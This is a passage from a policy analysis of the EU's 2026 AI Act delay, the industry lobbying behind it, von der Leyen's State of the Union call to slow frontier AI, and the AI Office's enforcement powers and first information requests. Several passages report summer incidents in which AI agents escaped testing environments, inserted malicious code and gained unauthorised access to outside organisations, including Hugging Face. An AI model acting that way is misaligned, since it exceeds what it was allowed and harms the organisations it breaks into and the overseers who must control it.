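Some people who wanted a lighter AI Act were disappointed too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gained time. She is right about the core requirements, which will be just as demanding in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. Her description fits the machinery sector less well, because the changes permanently removed it from the main regime.

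### Late standards or lobbying?

The standards were late, as the Commission said. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Parliament's research service, EPRS, found that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and that the rest were still in development. If the EU had kept the original date, the duties for AI used in hiring, credit and policing would have started before any harmonised standard was available.

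But the Commission itself was responsible for some of the missing specifications and guidance. The AI Act lets it write common specifications as a substitute for standards when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Act also required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but these were still "forthcoming" in May, according to Finance Connect. Parliament and the Council cited late specifications and guidance, and the late establishment of national authorities, among their reasons for the delay.

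The timing also suggests that the late standards were not the only reason for the delay. The standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause in July 2025, and the journalist questioning him said nobody expected the standards before summer 2026. By November the bodies had missed their second deadline, which gave the Commission a better reason to act, but it had also heard from the chief executives, several governments and Draghi.

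Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to show the industry's influence by comparing the Commission's proposals with lobbyists' written requests. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include the big American companies, had asked for the high-risk duties to wait until at least 12 months after the standards came out. CCIA, another technology lobby, wanted the AI Act delayed until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards came out. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act and then reform it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

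The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) found that seven of the eight changes it analysed closely matched the industry's positions. Only three of the eight concerned the AI Act, and the others concerned privacy law. A match does not prove that lobbying caused a change. The standards were late regardless of DIGITALEUROPE's complaints, and the Commission might still have linked the duties to the standards if it had met no lobbyists. The analysis also covers only what the Commission proposed, so it leaves out requests that the Commission turned down. The most important of these was a pause for general-purpose models, which both Meta and the chief executives wanted.

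The registration proposal is better evidence of industry influence. A company does not need a technical standard to fill in a database entry, so late standards cannot explain why the Commission wanted to abolish the duty. Two lobbies, DIGITALEUROPE and Dot Europe, had asked for this. The softer rule on staff training was also unrelated to standards. The Commission may sincerely have thought that these duties were not worth the paperwork, but businesses had supplied much of that argument.

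The evidence for American pressure is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Trump administration backed the campaign for a delay, but their comparison covers companies' requests, not the US government's. Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told members of Parliament in January 2026 that simplification "has nothing to do with US lobbying". Euronews (2026) quotes her as saying that the effort began long before the current US administration and grew out of European companies' complaints and the reports by Draghi and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister.

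Nikolay was right about the general programme, since von der Leyen had promised in September 2023 to cut reporting duties. But Nikolay's answer does not settle the question for the AI Act, which von der Leyen had not offered to reopen in her 2024 guidelines. Still, the public campaign to reopen it was largely European. European companies signed the July letter, and according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed to exempt industrial AI, although it also lists American pressure among the causes.

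The final law gave DIGITALEUROPE less than it had asked for. For companies to have 12 months with the finished standards before December 2027, CEN and CENELEC would have had to publish the whole set by the start of December 2026, and as of October they had published one of them.

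## Why did she call for slower frontier AI development in September 2026?

On 16 September 2026, seven weeks after the delay to the high-risk duties became law, von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to support calls for slower development of frontier models. She used the phrase "pace the frontier", which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had coined in an essay on 12 September, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei urged AI companies to slow the growth in their models' capabilities and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted the companies to ask Washington for an antitrust exemption, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

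Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that every company can already choose a safe pace and that the threat of liability gives it a strong reason to do so. American officials worried about losing ground to China, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) reported that the warnings had made little impression on President Trump.

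Amodei's essay gave von der Leyen a phrase and a proposal, but her Commission was alarmed before he published it. The Commission was already under pressure to respond to a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations. At the end of July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 11 September, the day before the essay, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

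### The address of 16 September

Von der Leyen warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she mentioned agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She also said that self-improving models posed a growing danger. The usual worry about such models is that each generation helps to build the next one faster, leaving less time to test them.

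Von der Leyen based her argument on what developers were saying. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on "self-recursive models", and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". This is partly reasonable, because developers see what their models can do before anyone else does, and a slowdown could cost them money. But they were not all "clear", since Zuckerberg had publicly disagreed the day before. Her argument also relied on the companies' judgement, although the Commission had its own AI safety team and the legal power to examine their models.

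She made two main proposals on safety. The first was to invite the main frontier companies to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", though she gave no date and did not name the companies, according to Stanciuc. The second was for the EU to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber, and the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a technology alliance with Canada among her plans.

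Von der Leyen had included evaluation and early warning in the framework she set out at Bletchley Park in 2023. Verification was a newer theme, and it could matter a lot for a slowdown because a company is unlikely to hold back for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

Von der Leyen presented safety as a condition for economic success. "By limiting the risks of AI, we can maximise the benefits," she said, as quoted in LaCasse's *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. She said Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. The Commission would present initiatives in November for using AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

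Von der Leyen's position did change, but less than Soares and Jahangir suggest. They call this a major shift from 2025, when she described a European AI as essential to the continent's independence. But in Paris in February that year, she had already argued that Europe could compete by applying AI to its industries. Her Commission also still planned gigafactories for training advanced models, and in the same speech she counted them among its achievements.

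Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, doubted that Europe could leave the frontier to others so easily. She agreed that it did not need to win the race to build ever larger models. But she said that frontier expertise, including the expertise needed to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself, so Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying them. This matters for safety as well as business, because a regulator has to hire people who understand the models it examines.

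The economic argument also helps to explain why von der Leyen could support a slowdown when Washington would not. Most of the companies that would have to slow down are American. If Europe expects to profit mainly from using AI, it loses relatively little when the frontier moves more slowly, and its own industry gains time. Her concern about safety could still be sincere, but she had little to lose by taking this position.

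Von der Leyen also continued to support simplification. Earlier in the address, she asked national governments for a "pact against gold-plating", the practice of adding domestic requirements to EU laws.

### Reactions to the speech

Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about the risks from advanced models. This was a warmer response than his organisation had given her 2023 speech. He still wanted Brussels to set limits that AI companies must not cross, have independent experts test the most powerful systems, and explain how it would deal with a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

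The last of these demands is the hardest for von der Leyen to meet. A meeting about supporting the industry's efforts can work only if the companies want to slow down. She did not say what would happen if one of them refused, or if they all changed their minds. His point about evaluation is partly a complaint about how it is done in practice, since the AI Act already lets the AI Office commission independent tests.

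Cori Crider, executive director of the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". Critics had said much the same about the extinction warning in 2023. The objection has some merit, because a public authority that borrows a company's description of a problem may also borrow its preferred solution, in this case a slowdown that the companies would organise among themselves. But those companies would have to accept outside evaluators and slower progress, and Meta and Nvidia, which also have much to gain from AI, were arguing against the slowdown.

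Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after her Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", a reference to the lobbying over the Digital Omnibus. His criticism fits the AI Act's high-risk rules better than its rules for frontier models, which the omnibus had barely changed. Von der Leyen had the frontier rules in mind when she called the Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

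Two members of the European Parliament thought the EU should use the law it already had. They spoke to Politico shortly before the address, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could go rogue. Michael McNamara, who had steered the Digital Omnibus on AI through Parliament, said the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said Europe now had to fully enforce the duties for systemic-risk models.

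Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed response in Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe. McNamara and Benifei have a partial answer, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. How much the EU can do to such a company depends on the AI Office's powers.

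### What the AI Office can do to a frontier model

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these conversations technical compliance dialogues and describes them as its "first tool of choice". Staff discuss with the company how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The office held such dialogues for a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now go further if talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three formal powers, which become more severe in turn:

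1. The office can demand information, such as technical documentation, reports on the model and summaries of its training data. It can seek a fine if the company refuses or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code.
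3. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply with the law or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, without waiting for national regulators, whose uneven work has slowed enforcement of the GDPR.

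A case can also end in an agreement. Before ordering any measures, the office can open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often promise to change their behaviour in return for an end to the investigation.

None of the three powers lets the office set the speed of a company's research. It could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer could carry on training the next one in the United States. McNamara was therefore right that the law covers the danger, but it does not provide the remedy Amodei proposed. Von der Leyen has no legal means of ordering a slowdown, which is the best defence of her decision to invite the companies to a meeting. The binding commitments may be the closest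 thing she has to such a power, since a company could in principle promise to hold back a model until it had passed certain tests, and the Commission could enforce the promise.

The AI Office is small for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but funding for those posts depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other groups wrote to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve".

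Using them against American companies could also cause political conflict with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

### How the office has used its powers

The AI Office began using the first power within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was three weeks before von der Leyen's speech, so the speech did not prompt enforcement.

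In October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the EU AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the two companies had received requests about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered the documents insufficient.

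Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act may not apply to the OpenAI agent because the agent was still in testing, and the Act's duties depend on a company offering a model in the EU. If the Act does not cover models in testing, the office would have little power over some of the accidents that von der Leyen cited as reasons for concern.

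By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the office had gone beyond information requests to a formal evaluation, a fine or a restriction. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the office needs the information before it can justify stronger action. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, began to apply to them, but fined none of them in the first year. The companies still began to take the law more seriously.

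### From the speech to December

Von der Leyen's meeting with the frontier companies does not appear to have taken place by early December, and the Commission does not seem to have announced a date. She had already returned to simplification in October, when she proposed an "only once" rule under which companies would report the same data to the authorities just once and AI would help officials use it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses*.

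The leaders of the 27 member states met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, the President of the European Council, had written in his invitation that a first dedicated discussion at their level "is now needed" because of AI's opportunities and its effect on Europe's economies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first", with funding and red tape ahead of guardrails. The dispute over the next EU budget was still unresolved when they met, and it was holding up the gigafactories.

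The choice of speakers was more balanced. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, which had asked for a pause in the AI Act, and from Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed how to build a European AI industry and how to make sure companies develop the technology responsibly.

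On 30 November von der Leyen received a plan for industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy on the subject and a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP. Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. He called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Gaveas (2026) reported in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* that the plan contains ten measures running to 2030 and prioritises six sectors. The plan also proposes reforms to taxation and the welfare state.

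Snabe wants European factories and hospitals to adopt AI faster, while von der Leyen wants a handful of companies to improve their most powerful models more slowly. These aims do not directly conflict, and a slowdown by those companies would give Europe longer to catch up. Conflict is more likely over the rules for AI in products and services, where "simpler" could mean clearer instructions or weaker safeguards. The Commission still has to decide which of Snabe's proposals to adopt, and it plans a first review of progress in March 2027.
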